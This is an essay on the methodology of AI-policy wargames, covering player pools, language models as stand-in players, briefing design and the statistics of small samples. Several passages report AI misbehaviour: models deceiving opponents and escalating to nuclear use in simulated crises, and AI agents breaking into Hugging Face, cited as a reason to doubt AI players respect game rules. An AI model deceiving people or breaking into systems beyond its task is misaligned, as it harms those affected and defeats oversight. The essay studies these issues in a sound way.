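In The Record's interview *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, Schneider recalls games with former heads of state and foreign ministers, military cyber officers and people who ran AI companies. She found that cyber experts and nuclear experts "play the crises very similarly" and differ mainly in the details. For instance, the cyber experts were more precise about how they would use a cyber weapon, and might call up reservists to help defend networks at home. She gives no figures, and she compared two kinds of specialist,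 so her finding doesn't show that students would play like either.

These details may matter little in a game about whether a cabinet would escalate after a theft of model weights, but they are most of what an organiser wants from a game meant to collect ideas.

### When the players and the scenario both change

RAND's mathematicians and social scientists built rival Cold War games in the 1950s. Emery (2021) recounts in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their game, while the social scientists held back in theirs. He attributes the difference mainly to the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. Testing whether mathematicians are more warlike would have required them to play the social scientists' game.

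The same difficulty affects comparisons within RAND's "Day After AGI" series. In the Business and Civil Society exercises, players acted as business and civil society leaders facing problems that AI had caused (summarised in Society Speaks, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario*, April 2026). In *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) draw on five RAND tabletop exercises, interviews and earlier research. They emphasise what companies and civil society can do about AI's risks, sometimes to make up for gaps in government action. They argue that private firms control most advanced AI and that the technology is moving faster than regulation.

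RAND's national-security exercises produced very different recommendations. After the Viral Uplift games, Shenk and colleagues proposed better monitoring of who is acquiring dangerous capabilities, biological surveillance, and more intelligence and counterintelligence, nearly all of which a state would have to run. But Smith and colleagues had asked the players of Robot Insurgency to recommend a response by the US government, a question that would lead people to talk mostly about the government even if they did not overlook the private sector.

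Players in the business exercises also "took on roles", so some may have been the same sort of analysts who play the National Security Council in other exercises. The difference could come from the players' careers, their roles, the crisis or the question. RAND could separate these by giving the Viral Uplift scenario to one group of real executives and another of former officials, and asking each group what should happen in the next week and who should do it. If the executives turned to their suppliers and insurers while the officials turned to the intelligence agencies, the difference would most likely come from the players.

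### The Stanford experiment with language models

If software could replace scarce officials, most of an organiser's recruitment problems would disappear. *Human vs. Machine* describes how the Stanford researchers tested this by giving the same crisis to experts and language models in separate games. The 48 human teams had 214 players from universities, the intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government. The players came from many countries, although the researchers acknowledge a bias towards American perspectives.

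The teams advised the US president as many small Chinese militia vessels confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move, the players set rules for using an AI-enabled weapon. Depending on the version of the scenario, they were told that the weapon was very accurate or less accurate, and that its crew was well or poorly trained. By the second move, the president had used the weapon regardless of their advice, and it had misfired and caused casualties among the Chinese militia. China was now seeking to escalate in some versions and content with the status quo in others. The players could choose among 21 actions over the two moves.

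The researchers then gave the material to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now superseded. A single model wrote the whole conversation among a team's six players and then the team's decisions, using backgrounds like those of the real players. The researchers ran 80 games for each arrangement they tested.

| Players | Actions chosen about as often as by the experts | Reacted to the weapon's accuracy | Reacted to the crew's training | Reacted to China's posture | Aggressive in move two after de-escalating in move one |
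|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | | No | No | Yes | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 of 21 | No | Yes | Yes | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 of 21 | No | No | Yes | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 of 21 | No | No | Yes | 86% |

The three models chose many actions at different rates from the experts. All three were more likely to choose the rule "hold fire unless fired upon", and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets. After the misfire, all three were more likely to increase American arms production. The newest model matched the experts on the fewest actions, so more capable models don't necessarily play more like humans.

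GPT-4 and GPT-4o look better on response because, like the experts, they reacted only to China's posture. But in two of the three matches, neither the models nor the experts reacted, which is the same weak kind of agreement that Guntermann and Lenz found in Kertzer's data. The experts may also have reacted to the weapon's accuracy, but too slightly for the researchers to detect with 48 teams.

GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often when the researchers included the president's three priorities in the instructions, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Longer simulated conversations also made the models' decisions more aggressive, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression. But the longer conversations also led the models to choose more actions in total, which made them less like the experts.

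The most damaging result for anyone who wants to replace particular people with a model is that changing the simulated players' professions, ages or genders made no significant difference to any action. The researchers then described every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" in some games and an "aggressive sociopath" in others, and still found no significant difference in either move. If an organiser asked such a model to play a cautious Chinese minister and an impulsive American one, the two would presumably play in much the same way.

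The simulated conversations had what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". The characters made short statements and hardly responded to each other except to agree. Telling the model that the players had to argue their way to an agreement didn't help. GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote better discussions than GPT-3.5, and the researchers expected later models to improve further. They also thought that using a separate model for each player might help. A real committee's disagreements often show what it was unsure about, so a model that leaves them out would be useless as a substitute in discussion-based exercises like RAND's.

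### Have newer models fixed this?

Newer models are certainly not harmonious when they play opponents. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing countries in simulated nuclear crises. They tried to deceive each other about what they would do, and reasoned about what the other side believed. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the simulations, according to League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*

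League and Dawson expected similar results from their own game, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute. The countries avoided war, though they staged nuclear demonstrations. They avoided war again when the researchers gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons. Then the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models began a nuclear war. League and Dawson suspect that this objective, rather than a general aggressiveness in the models, led to the war. They ran each version only a few times and say they can't be sure. Their players could also write any move, while Payne's chose from a menu.

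SIGNAL offers some support for their suspicion. Reddie and Goldblum's figures imply that people used nuclear weapons in about 73% of the games with only high-yield weapons. Human players can evidently be quite warlike too when they are competing for points and the destruction isn't real. Before blaming a model for escalating, an organiser should have people play the same game with the same objectives.

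Results also vary with the choice of model. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which foreign-policy advice differed widely between models and depended on which country was acting. In one evaluation that used records of the UN Security Council, models generally favoured Western countries and disfavoured Russia. This matters because organisers are especially tempted to use models for foreign roles that nobody else can fill. A model that has learned about China mostly from Western writing could repeat the stereotypes of Western players in every run.

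Models also have trouble playing characters who know less than they do. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes tests of whether a model playing a character would use information that the character couldn't have, such as a remark made out of earshot. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did so in most of their replies, even though most of these models could correctly identify what the character had perceived. Most of the proprietary models used only what the character knew. But some models succeeded or failed depending on details as minor as the wording of the character's description.

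A single model playing both governments in Intelligence Rising would have access to both sides' secret actions. The organiser can instead run a separate copy for each team and give it only the information that team has. Each copy would still have what the model learned in training. A model playing the president may draw on far more knowledge of chip manufacturing than any president has, so it would be a poor choice for a game about how an ill-informed leader reacts.

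Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever replace people in matrix games, in which players argue over the effects of their actions. She points out that people forget things, hold grudges and have favourites among the other players, which resembles how people make decisions in a real conflict. She also doubts that a model would keep a secret or respect the purpose of a game, and cites the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

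The argument about grudges is weaker than it looks, because a student playing a defence minister doesn't share the minister's grudges either and may bring irrelevant ones. Cohen's worry about rule-breaking is more practical, since an AI player with access to the organiser's files might read the facilitator's notes. The simplest precaution is not to give it access. She is probably right that a model's moves are a bad guide to human behaviour for now, but that may change.

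### The case for using models anyway

*It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for using AI players. A typical analytical wargame for the US government costs from hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. The best players are busy, and people connected to the Chinese or Russian governments are even harder to get. With AI players, an organiser could run many short games for the price of one and vary the starting conditions, instead of examining only one path to war. One of its three authors works for Scale AI, a company with government customers, but anyone who has tried to organise a wargame with officials will recognise the complaints about cost and scheduling.

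The CIA and IQT have tried a more modest use of AI, as an assistant to human players. In their game of April 2025, described in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis with the help of GPT-4o. They could choose assistants with different characters, including a Pacifist, an Aggressor, a Tactician and a Strategist. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said the assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. The average rating was 4.25 out of 5, which together with the other figures implies that only four people answered. All of them thought the assistant seemed accurate, but their impression doesn't establish that its facts were right.

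One player, who had much more experience writing instructions for AI than the rest, made more varied requests, put more work into refining the output, and was the only one to ask the assistant for its sources and reasoning. A single player is weak evidence, but this suggests that experts and novices may also differ in how they use AI. If a team relies on an AI assistant, its decisions will depend partly on whether anyone questions the assistant's answers.

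The Snow Globe team's report that its assistants behaved distinctively doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford result about pacifists and sociopaths, because the two tests measured different things. The Aggressor assistant produced a detailed list of military options when a player asked for one, while the Stanford researchers counted which actions a simulated team finally chose. An aggressive persona can change what a model writes without changing which actions it chooses. The choice of model also matters. In an earlier trial with Mistral 7B, a small model, personalised assistants behaved surprisingly alike and often leaned towards negotiation even when that didn't suit their character. The larger GPT-3.5 had this problem to a lesser degree.

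An essay in War on the Rocks argues that language models playing wargames provide data about language models. Models can still help test and run games. A designer can run a new game fifty times with AI players to find an unclear rule or a turn with no decisions to make, before an official takes an afternoon to play it. Models can propose moves for a human team to accept or reject. They can also play a minor country that would otherwise go unplayed, as long as the report identifies the role and the model. In the open-ended games that Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Shall We Play a Game?*, a model can at least respond to a move that the designer didn't foresee.

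Letting a model stand in for the people a game is about requires more evidence. League and Dawson want researchers to calibrate AI players first, and the Stanford design is one way to do it. People and models play the same game separately, and researchers change one thing at a time, then compare how often each group chooses each action and how much the change affects those choices. An organiser without 214 experts can still repeat the pacifist test in an afternoon. If describing the Chinese premier as a pacifist and then as a warmonger produces the same moves, the carefully researched role brief for the premier probably isn't affecting the model's play either.

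## How do briefings and role instructions change the result?

Human players respond to their briefs, sometimes more than the organiser intended. Their decisions then partly reflect the facts and words the organiser chose, and readers can easily mistake the organiser's influence for something the players found out.

### What a briefing can repair

Organisers use briefings to give players facts about AI, describe their roles, set their goals and teach them the rules. Facts are the easiest to supply. An expert can explain in about a minute that a deleted model may survive as a copy, and a player who has heard this will probably ask where the copies are. A briefing can't supply technical judgement, which takes much longer to acquire. For example, someone who has tested models for years may read a safety report that lists no problems and suspect that the testers stopped too early.

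The organiser also has to decide how much to tell the players. Weuve and colleagues count both missing information and overly specific information among the ways a scenario can fail. Players acting as ministers who learn only that thieves have copied a model must work out how to look for the copies. If the brief lists three data centres where the copies are held, the players will plan three raids and may never wonder whether there is a fourth copy.

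Players also have to believe the facts. Weuve and colleagues, following Perla, suggest showing players the range of possible outcomes and their rough odds in advance, so that they put an unlikely result down to bad luck rather than "a dastardly plot of the control team". This works for missiles because armies have tested them and have a basis for the odds. In an AI wargame, the odds are often the organiser's guesses, and players who notice this may trust the odds less.

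A role brief can list an office's legal powers and the people who can block its decisions, but it can't replace years in an institution. Those years teach an official, for example, that the department's lawyers will object to anything they first hear about in the meeting. *Team Training for Collaborative Cross-Functional Problem-Solving in Wargaming Exercises* (Jensen, Teo and Townsend, 2023) describes a similar problem in the US Army, where many officers who join a senior commander's staff know their own speciality but have never represented it at that level.

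Jensen and colleagues' solution is a two-hour practice exercise before the full wargame. Six participants represent specialities such as intelligence, aviation and supply. An instructor posts prompts from a checklist, and the participants work out which questions the staff would have to ask, without having to answer them. The exercise takes as long as an entire RAND session, but a team playing an AI company could do a twenty-minute version. Its security chief, lawyer and head of research would each say what they would need from the others if somebody stole the company's best model. The evidence for the exercise is feedback from experienced instructors, which doesn't establish that staffs play better after doing it.

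Goals are easy to get wrong. Players told to defeat one country may start a war with another in the process, because the organiser thought it too obvious to mention that they shouldn't. Weuve and colleagues think this is especially likely when the players' real jobs are more junior than their roles. Similarly, a player acting as a chief executive whose only goal is to build AGI first may release a model that no real company would dare to release. Some organisers rank the goals to prevent this, as the Stanford researchers did with the president's priorities.

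Players also need to know what they are allowed to do. When about 40 players tested an AI wargame in Berkeley, California, some couldn't tell whether the team called "The AI" was a superintelligent machine or a group of people misusing powerful models. The difference matters because the police can arrest people but not a machine. It also wasn't clear what the game master would permit, and a team that wanted to release a new model could just declare that it had done so.

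A longer rulebook may not help. Weuve and colleagues point out that one could probably teach noughts and crosses with half a dozen examples and no words. An AI wargame is too complicated to teach by examples alone, but a practice turn that doesn't count would show players how the facilitator treats vague or impossible orders. The facilitator should set the practice turn in a different crisis from the game's, so that players don't rehearse their decisions for the real one.

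### RAND's two hours without homework

RAND doesn't ask its players to prepare, because Smith and colleagues wanted to repeat the exercise with as wide a range of people as possible. In each turn, players rely on the expert's briefing and the courses of action their fictional staffs propose.

The format also saves time by having players assume that politics, technology and the country's weak points are much as they are today, unless the scenario specifies otherwise. RAND asks only for "light roleplay". Somebody playing the treasury secretary represents the interests and responsibilities of that office but isn't bound by them, and doesn't have to imitate any past or present secretary. A player who has never worked at the Treasury can therefore take part without studying it first.

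One drawback is that readers can't tell whose opinion they are getting. If the treasury secretary opposes shutting down the banks' computers, the player may be defending the department's interests or may personally think it's a bad idea. Players also have little time to correct a misunderstanding. If the two briefings and the closing discussion take 40 minutes, each of 13 players has about six minutes to speak in the remaining 80.

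The prepared options are realistic, since real cabinet members also get papers from their staffs, but such options make it harder to know which ideas came from the players. In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, the US government is weighing military options against hostile states and considering a shutdown of digital systems. RAND also invited the players to discuss who was behind the attack. Its report presents attribution as a key need, and questions about a large-scale shutdown came up in all four runs. Because every group started with the same prompts, this agreement is weaker evidence of what the players would have raised on their own.

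The players did add something on both subjects. They worked out that the best response to a Chinese attack would rule out the best response to a rogue AI, and they doubted that a large-scale shutdown was possible. But some of the rarer ideas may be better evidence of what people think of for themselves, though they would rank near the bottom if findings were ordered by how many runs produced them. In one run, players pointed out that the rogue AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they planned to use to coordinate the response. If this was not in their briefing, it is the kind of idea RAND would want a broad range of players to produce.

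Weuve and colleagues accept that a game can leave out realistic options if its purpose requires it. For instance, a sponsor may want to learn about military responses even though a real government would try diplomacy first. The omission becomes a problem when a report presents the players' choice from a short list as their preference among everything a government could do. RAND could reduce this risk by asking players to take about three minutes to write down their own first response before they see the staff papers.

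### Two AI Futures games with opposite endings

The AI Futures Project's exercise takes longer and relies more on role-play. One player reports that it lasted more than six hours. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes it as a structured role-play that proceeds month by month. Play starts in January 2028, when a leading American company has built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. The roles include the US government, China, and the company's leadership and safety team.

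With this much time, players can bargain, break promises and face the consequences, much as the students did in Green and Armstrong's experiments. But they also have to accept more of the organiser's assumptions. The notice continues: "From here, progress accelerates." A player who expects a lack of chips or electricity to slow AI progress can't find out what would happen if it did. The game can show how people might behave during an acceleration, but repeated runs aren't evidence that progress will accelerate.

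Two of these games show how much role instructions might matter. In the first, the American government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and humanity won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance of AI unacceptable. The other human players acted as they expected their real counterparts to, and the AIs won easily.

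One player in both games attributed the difference to bargaining power. If the United States proposes a pause, China is happy to accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future, because otherwise the United States wins the race. If China proposes the pause, it has nothing to offer an American government that isn't afraid of losing control of AI. In the second game, China couldn't even win over economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the United States.

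The argument is plausible, but the endings are weak evidence for it, because each version was run only once. If the instructions had made no difference and each side had an even chance of winning, two games would still end differently half the time. The AI player also drew the AI's goals from a range that included harmful, harmless and mixed ones, so the humans may have faced a more dangerous opponent in the second game. Another participant thought China's players should have been bolder. Those players also had little time, since play began only about nine months before superintelligence.

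Even with twenty runs of each version, the results would still depend on the other role instructions. The players representing the American government in the second game did what they expected a real administration to do, and they evidently expected it to refuse. If they were wrong, every run would repeat the mistake. The two games are better for answering a conditional question, such as what China could achieve if Washington wasn't worried about AI, than for predicting whether there will be a pause.

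The AI's own instructions also influenced the second game. One of its goals was to follow OpenAI's Model Spec, a published document about how the company's models should behave. It therefore put principles such as human rights first and its system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives a model, second. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it became important who physically controlled the computers and could write the system prompt. If the AI had simply wanted to survive, as in Steven Adler's session, the players would have had much less reason to fight over that control.

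### The technology tree as a lesson

A session of Intelligence Rising is too short for a course on AI, so players learn largely during play, from a chart of technologies called the "technology tree". A team that wants a powerful system has to find out which technologies it depends on and research those first. After a few turns, a diplomat who had never thought about AI research can explain why one advance depends on another.

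This is probably more memorable than a lecture, but it makes the designers' theory of AI progress hard to question. Suppose a company on the chart must automate its own research before it can build AGI. Players will learn to treat automated research as a warning, and the government teams may sensibly plan to intervene at that point. In reality, automated research and AGI might arrive together, or a company might keep its automated research secret, and the plan that players learned by playing well would fail.

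Rules also influence what players pay attention to. Weuve and colleagues warn that a wargame's models (the tables and formulas that produce its outcomes) draw play towards whatever they represent well. In Intelligence Rising, research has a chart and dice, while the success of a treaty depends mostly on the facilitator. Players who like to see progress may put more effort into research for that reason alone.

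Players also take a lesson from the pace of AI progress in the game, which Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues deliberately set faster than they expected in reality. If players expect powerful AI sooner in CSER's survey after the game than in the one before it, this shows that the game is persuasive, but not that the players are right, because they have partly adopted a date that the designers chose.

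The fast pace turned out to be closer to reality, so players who believed the game were probably better informed than before. But that was due to the designers' choice of pace, or to luck. An organiser could test how much players simply absorb the game's assumptions by giving some groups a chart with slower progress. If those groups' expectations moved later by about as much as the chart did, a survey of players' timelines would measure little more than the designers' own expectations.

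The chart does less to fix what players do along the way. Its designers decided how soon a company could reach a dangerous system, but players chose whether to spend their talent on safety first, though a fast chart gives them fewer turns to do so.

### Playing to win, or to please the boss

Players may also ignore the purpose of the game and try to win it. Downes-Martin sees some good in this, because wanting to win makes players inventive and committed, though it also leads some of them to cheat. It does harm when the way to win conflicts with what the organiser wants to learn. His example is a game meant to explore how leaders could calm down a major war, but designed so that players are rewarded for escalating. The AI equivalent would be a game about whether companies share safety discoveries, in which the first company to build AGI wins. If no company shares anything, the scoring may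 be the only reason.

He advises organisers to publish explicit victory conditions that match the purpose of the game and to hold players to its procedures, especially those for collecting data, since a team in a hurry to win will skip the form for recording its reasons. In the analysis, he would compare the disadvantages of the plans players considered, not the advantages.

But explicit victory conditions can give away the answer. A designer who wanted to improve the Berkeley game considered giving each team its own victory conditions, with everybody else losing if the AI achieves its goal. Players would then know from the start that the AI is their common enemy. That's fine in a game about how to contain a dangerous AI, but it would ruin a game about whether governments would recognise the danger in time. The designer also considered having no victory conditions, but that would probably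 be less satisfying to play. Players might also make up their own conditions without the organiser knowing what they were.

Players also bring loyalties from work that compete with the goals in their brief. To counter this, the organiser can make players report the drawbacks of their own decisions, and can also put a plan's sponsors on the opposing side with the job of defeating the plan.

Sponsors and their staff can distort a brief too. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, writes that some sponsors want a wargame to promote an answer they already have. Others leave the preparations to staff who misunderstand what the sponsor wants. When one sponsor's staff told him the sponsor's highest priority, he refused to go on until he had met the sponsor, who flatly contradicted them. He recommends asking the sponsor in person "What do you want?", "Why do you want it?" and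 "Why don't you have it?", in that order. An organiser who skips this conversation may write clear, consistent victory conditions for a game that doesn't meet the sponsor's needs.

### One chief executive, two briefs

The following imaginary briefs are for the same role in the same situation. The first is fairly neutral.

> You are the chief executive of an American AI company. Your board can dismiss you. Your newest model writes most of your company's code. Tests have found no sign that it deceives its users, but members of your safety team disagree about how much the tests can show. Your head of research thinks a Chinese rival is between three and twelve months behind. Your security chief thinks a foreign state could steal the model. You have enough money for ten months. You want the company to survive and to build AGI first, and you want AGI to be safe. You decide how to weigh these aims.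 You may release, restrict or delay the model, move staff between teams, negotiate with anyone, or try something else.

The second is leading.

> You are the visionary chief executive of the American company closest to AGI. A Chinese rival may be only three months behind, and if it gets there first, your life's work will have been for nothing. Your newest model has passed its safety tests, although some of your staff are still asking for more time. Your money runs out in ten months. You win if your company is the first to build AGI. Each turn, you choose one action: release the model, speed up research, or raise more money.

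The organiser could defend every statement of fact in the second brief, since three months is within the research chief's estimate and the model did pass its tests. But players are likely to make different moves depending on which version they read.

| Part of the brief | Likely moves after the neutral version | Likely moves after the leading version |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese rival | Find out how far behind it is, then decide whether there is time to slow down | Speed up at once |
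| The safety tests | Ask what the tests could have missed, or bring in outside testers | Overrule the staff and release the model |
| Theft | Spend money on security, or ask the government for protection | None, because the player hasn't heard of the danger |
| The goal | Offer the rival a joint delay if both sides can check it | Refuse any deal that risks coming second |
| The permitted actions | Possibly something the organiser didn't expect | One of the three on the list |

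Suppose ten groups play with the leading version of the brief and nine chief executives release the model. A report could truthfully state that nine out of ten players "chose to deploy despite internal safety concerns", but readers would need to see the brief to know how little choice those players had. An organiser who fears AI more than China could just as easily get nine delays by writing a brief that describes the chief executive as "the last person able to prevent a catastrophe".

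The neutral version also influences players, because it mentions theft and so more of them will pay for security. An organiser who wanted to know whether executives would think of theft unprompted would have to remove that sentence. In a game about safety testing, though, the chief executive should probably get the warning, because otherwise an unrelated theft may end the game before anybody has tested anything. Which facts belong in a brief depends on which decisions the organiser wants the players to make unaided.

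### Finding out what the brief did

A pilot run is the obvious way to start. The Berkeley game originally included the European Union, but its designers dropped the role because the players found little to do. A pilot can also reveal a leading brief. If every test player makes the same first move, the organiser should ask which sentence in the brief made that move seem the only sensible one. The designer's colleagues should not be test players, because they already know what the brief is supposed to mean. The sponsor should attend the pilot, because discovering a disagreement about the game's purpose is much less disruptive then than during the real game.

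Weuve and colleagues say designers should ask whether the players understand their goals, and then "How can you tell?" A short test just before play would answer this. It would cover only the game, unlike a test of AI knowledge at registration. Each player could write down what their character wants, who can overrule that character, and what the AI in the scenario can do without human help. If half the players in chief executive roles don't know that the board can dismiss them, the organiser can explain this to everybody before it affects a decision.

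The test would also show where players filled gaps in the brief differently. For example, RAND's instruction to assume a world like today's depends on what each player thinks today's world is like. One player may picture chatbots, while another may picture the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

During play, the organiser can ask players to give a reason for each important decision. An analyst can then sort the reasons by source, such as the brief, the player's career or another team's move. If most players in the chief executive role write that they released the model because the rival was three months behind, the finding depends heavily on that figure. Downes-Martin also suggests asking players about real decisions they made in similar situations. A former official who delays a release in the game, and once delayed an export licence for a similar reason, is more convincing than one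 who can't recall delaying anything.

Players' written reasons aren't enough to show whether the brief swayed them. If Jervis is right that people understand their own decisions poorly, a player swayed by the word "visionary" is unlikely to write that down. A better check is for the organiser to randomly assign some groups the neutral brief and others the leading one, keep everything else the same, and see whether their decisions differ.

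Comparing two versions of a brief in full games takes more games than most organisers can run. Suppose ten groups play each version, and the chief executive releases the model in three games with the neutral version and eight with the leading one. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur about 7% of the time. A simpler test is to have forty people who won't be playing each read one of the two versions, chosen at random, and write down their first move, which would take ten minutes. This can't show how a brief affects bargaining in the fourth turn, but it would reveal a brief as one-sided as the second one above.

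RAND has changed its briefs between runs, though only to sharpen the discussion. This probably improved the later sessions but made them harder to compare with the earlier ones. Smith and colleagues also proposed more deliberate changes for future runs, such as letting the players learn quickly who launched the attack or giving the country better-protected infrastructure.

Each of these would make a useful experiment if RAND changed one thing at a time and ran the old and new versions in the same months with similar players. If groups that know who launched the attack still can't agree on a response, better attribution wouldn't have solved the first players' problem, even though they asked for it.

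## What can be concluded from an unrepresentative group of players?

A neutral brief can't make up for a group of similar players. Most organisers of AI wargames recruit whoever they can reach, and these players may differ from the real decision-makers in ways that affect their moves. How much this matters depends on the conclusion. It can invalidate an estimate of how often a government would pause AI development, but it barely affects the observation that one team found a clever way to hide a stolen model.

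### The players of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has the best-documented player pool of any long-running AI wargame. Its 43 games took almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. They spread by word of mouth and were concentrated in Britain. Besides the British, American and online games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues count three in Belgium, two in Sweden, and one each in France and Singapore.

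Five of the games, fewer than one in eight, were held at effective altruism conferences. Those games had 20 to 60 players each, while the others usually had 8 to 12, so roughly a fifth to a half of all the players took part at the conferences.

The facilitators count at least 39 games with expert players, but their experts include people still training to work in AI development or governance. They are sure of only ten games in which most players already worked in the field. Nineteen of the 43 games were for university courses, student groups or other training courses. The facilitators describe their players as mostly younger, more educated and more affluent people from Europe and North America.

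A pool of players can differ from the public and still resemble the target population, the people whose decisions the game is about. Presidents and chief executives, for example, are also richer and better educated than most people. The players in the Stanford crisis game under-represented some groups, as *Human vs. Machine* acknowledges, because the national-security community does too. This is fairly harmless in a game about that community's decisions. Age and profession are bigger problems for Intelligence Rising, since few of its players are likely to have run a ministry or a large company.

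The target population can also be very small. The United States has one president at a time, and only a few people head the leading AI companies. A group of players cannot be a representative sample of one person, but an organiser can still ask what kinds of people might hold the office during a crisis and how likely each kind is.

### Different pools, different expectations

In August 2026 Anthropic put mostly the same questions about AI to its own staff and to a sample of US adults. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, think AI could handle at least 80% of their current job by then. The figures come from 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*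 (2026), a Korean summary of the study. People who work for one AI company, and may profit from its success, can't represent AI experts in general, but wargame organisers invite people like them.

Forecasters' dates for advanced AI lie decades apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026), gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it comes this century. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected it in 2047. The institute also sets a lower bar, since its AGI only has to outperform 90th-percentile professionals at mainly non-physical work, so in that respect the disagreement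 is even wider than the dates suggest. But the panel answered in April and May, while Lifland and colleagues wrote in November, after new evidence had changed their forecasts considerably, and some of the panel may have changed their forecasts since then too.

Suppose a game opens with a company telling the president that it is three months from AGI. A player who expects AGI in 2027 will start planning for it, while one who expects it in 2050 may suspect that the company wants a subsidy and order an audit. The organiser can remove this difference by stating in the scenario brief that the company is right, but then the game can't show whether a real president would believe the company.

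Different pools of players agree on some questions. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public, and the median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow by 2.5% a year. Sacher and colleagues also found that people who expect AI to do more of their own job expect higher unemployment, with much the same link among Anthropic's staff as among other workers. A player's employer is therefore only a rough guide to their beliefs, so an organiser should ask players about the belief that matters to the decision.

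An unrepresentative pool may also be better informed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. This is a good reason to invite AI experts to a game about the best response to a crisis, but not to trust them as stand-ins for a minister who shares the public's expectations, since the minister will act on those expectations even if they are wrong.

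### The arithmetic of a skewed pool

Imagine a game in which one player acts as president and decides alone whether to pause AI development. Players of type A pause in 60% of games and players of type B in 20%. If the pool is 80% type A, the game will show a pause in 52% of runs, because 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%. If only 20% of the people who might really be president are type A, the figure should be 28%. The general formula for the error is:

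*bias = the sum, over all player types, of (share in the pool − share in the target population) × that type's rate of the behaviour*

In the example, this is (0.8 − 0.2) × 60% + (0.2 − 0.8) × 20%, or 24 percentage points. With only two types, the bias is the difference in shares multiplied by the difference in behaviour, here 0.6 × 40 points. A badly skewed pool therefore causes no bias if both types behave alike. Critics of a game usually point to the shares because those are visible, but the differences in behaviour matter just as much, and hardly anyone has measured them.

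The number of runs doesn't appear in the formula, so more runs can't close the gap between 52% and 28%. They only reduce the effect of luck. With 10 runs, the margin of error is about 31 points either way, so the range around 52% still includes the correct figure of 28%. With 100 runs, the margin shrinks to about 10 points and the range no longer includes 28%, which leaves the organiser more confident in the wrong number.

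Teams can enlarge the error. Suppose three players drawn at random from the pool decide by majority vote, and each votes as they would have decided alone. The team pauses in 53% of games with the organiser's pool, but would pause in only 19% with players who matched the target population. The bias grows from 24 points for individual players to 34 for teams. Real teams argue before they decide, and a persuasive minority could push the figure either way.

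When an organiser compares two versions of a scenario, the bias cancels out if the change between them affects both types of player equally, as with the students and officials who differed only in level.

### Why a team counts once

Most games also provide fewer observations than they have players. The Stanford crisis game had 214 players in 48 teams, and each team chose its actions together, so the game provides 48 observations of a decision. If half the teams had chosen an action, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points. Counting each player as a separate observation would wrongly halve that to about 7 points.

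Players' opinions can provide more independent evidence if they write them down before anyone speaks. The standard correction for similarity within teams divides the number of players by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the team size and *ρ* measures how alike teammates' opinions are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers') to 1 (identical). With about 4.5 players per team and a *ρ* of 1, the 214 players count as 48 independent players. If *ρ* is 0.3, perhaps because colleagues tend to sit together, they count as about 105.

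For many questions, each game should count as a single observation. Teams in Intelligence Rising react to one another, so if the Alphabet team rushes its research, the Tencent team probably will too. For such questions, the 43 games provide at most 43 observations, however many teams and players took part. RAND's 52 runs covered nine scenarios, so there are only about six observations of each.

### What can "it never happened" prove?

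If players never do something, the number of independent runs determines how strongly this suggests that they never would. When a behaviour has probability *p* in each run, the chance of not seeing it in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a behaviour doesn't appear in 4 runs, the upper bound on how often it occurs is about 53%. The bound falls to 26% after 10 runs without it, 14% after 20 and 7% after 43. So an idea that no group raised in RAND's four Robot Insurgency runs could still occur to about half of all similar groups.

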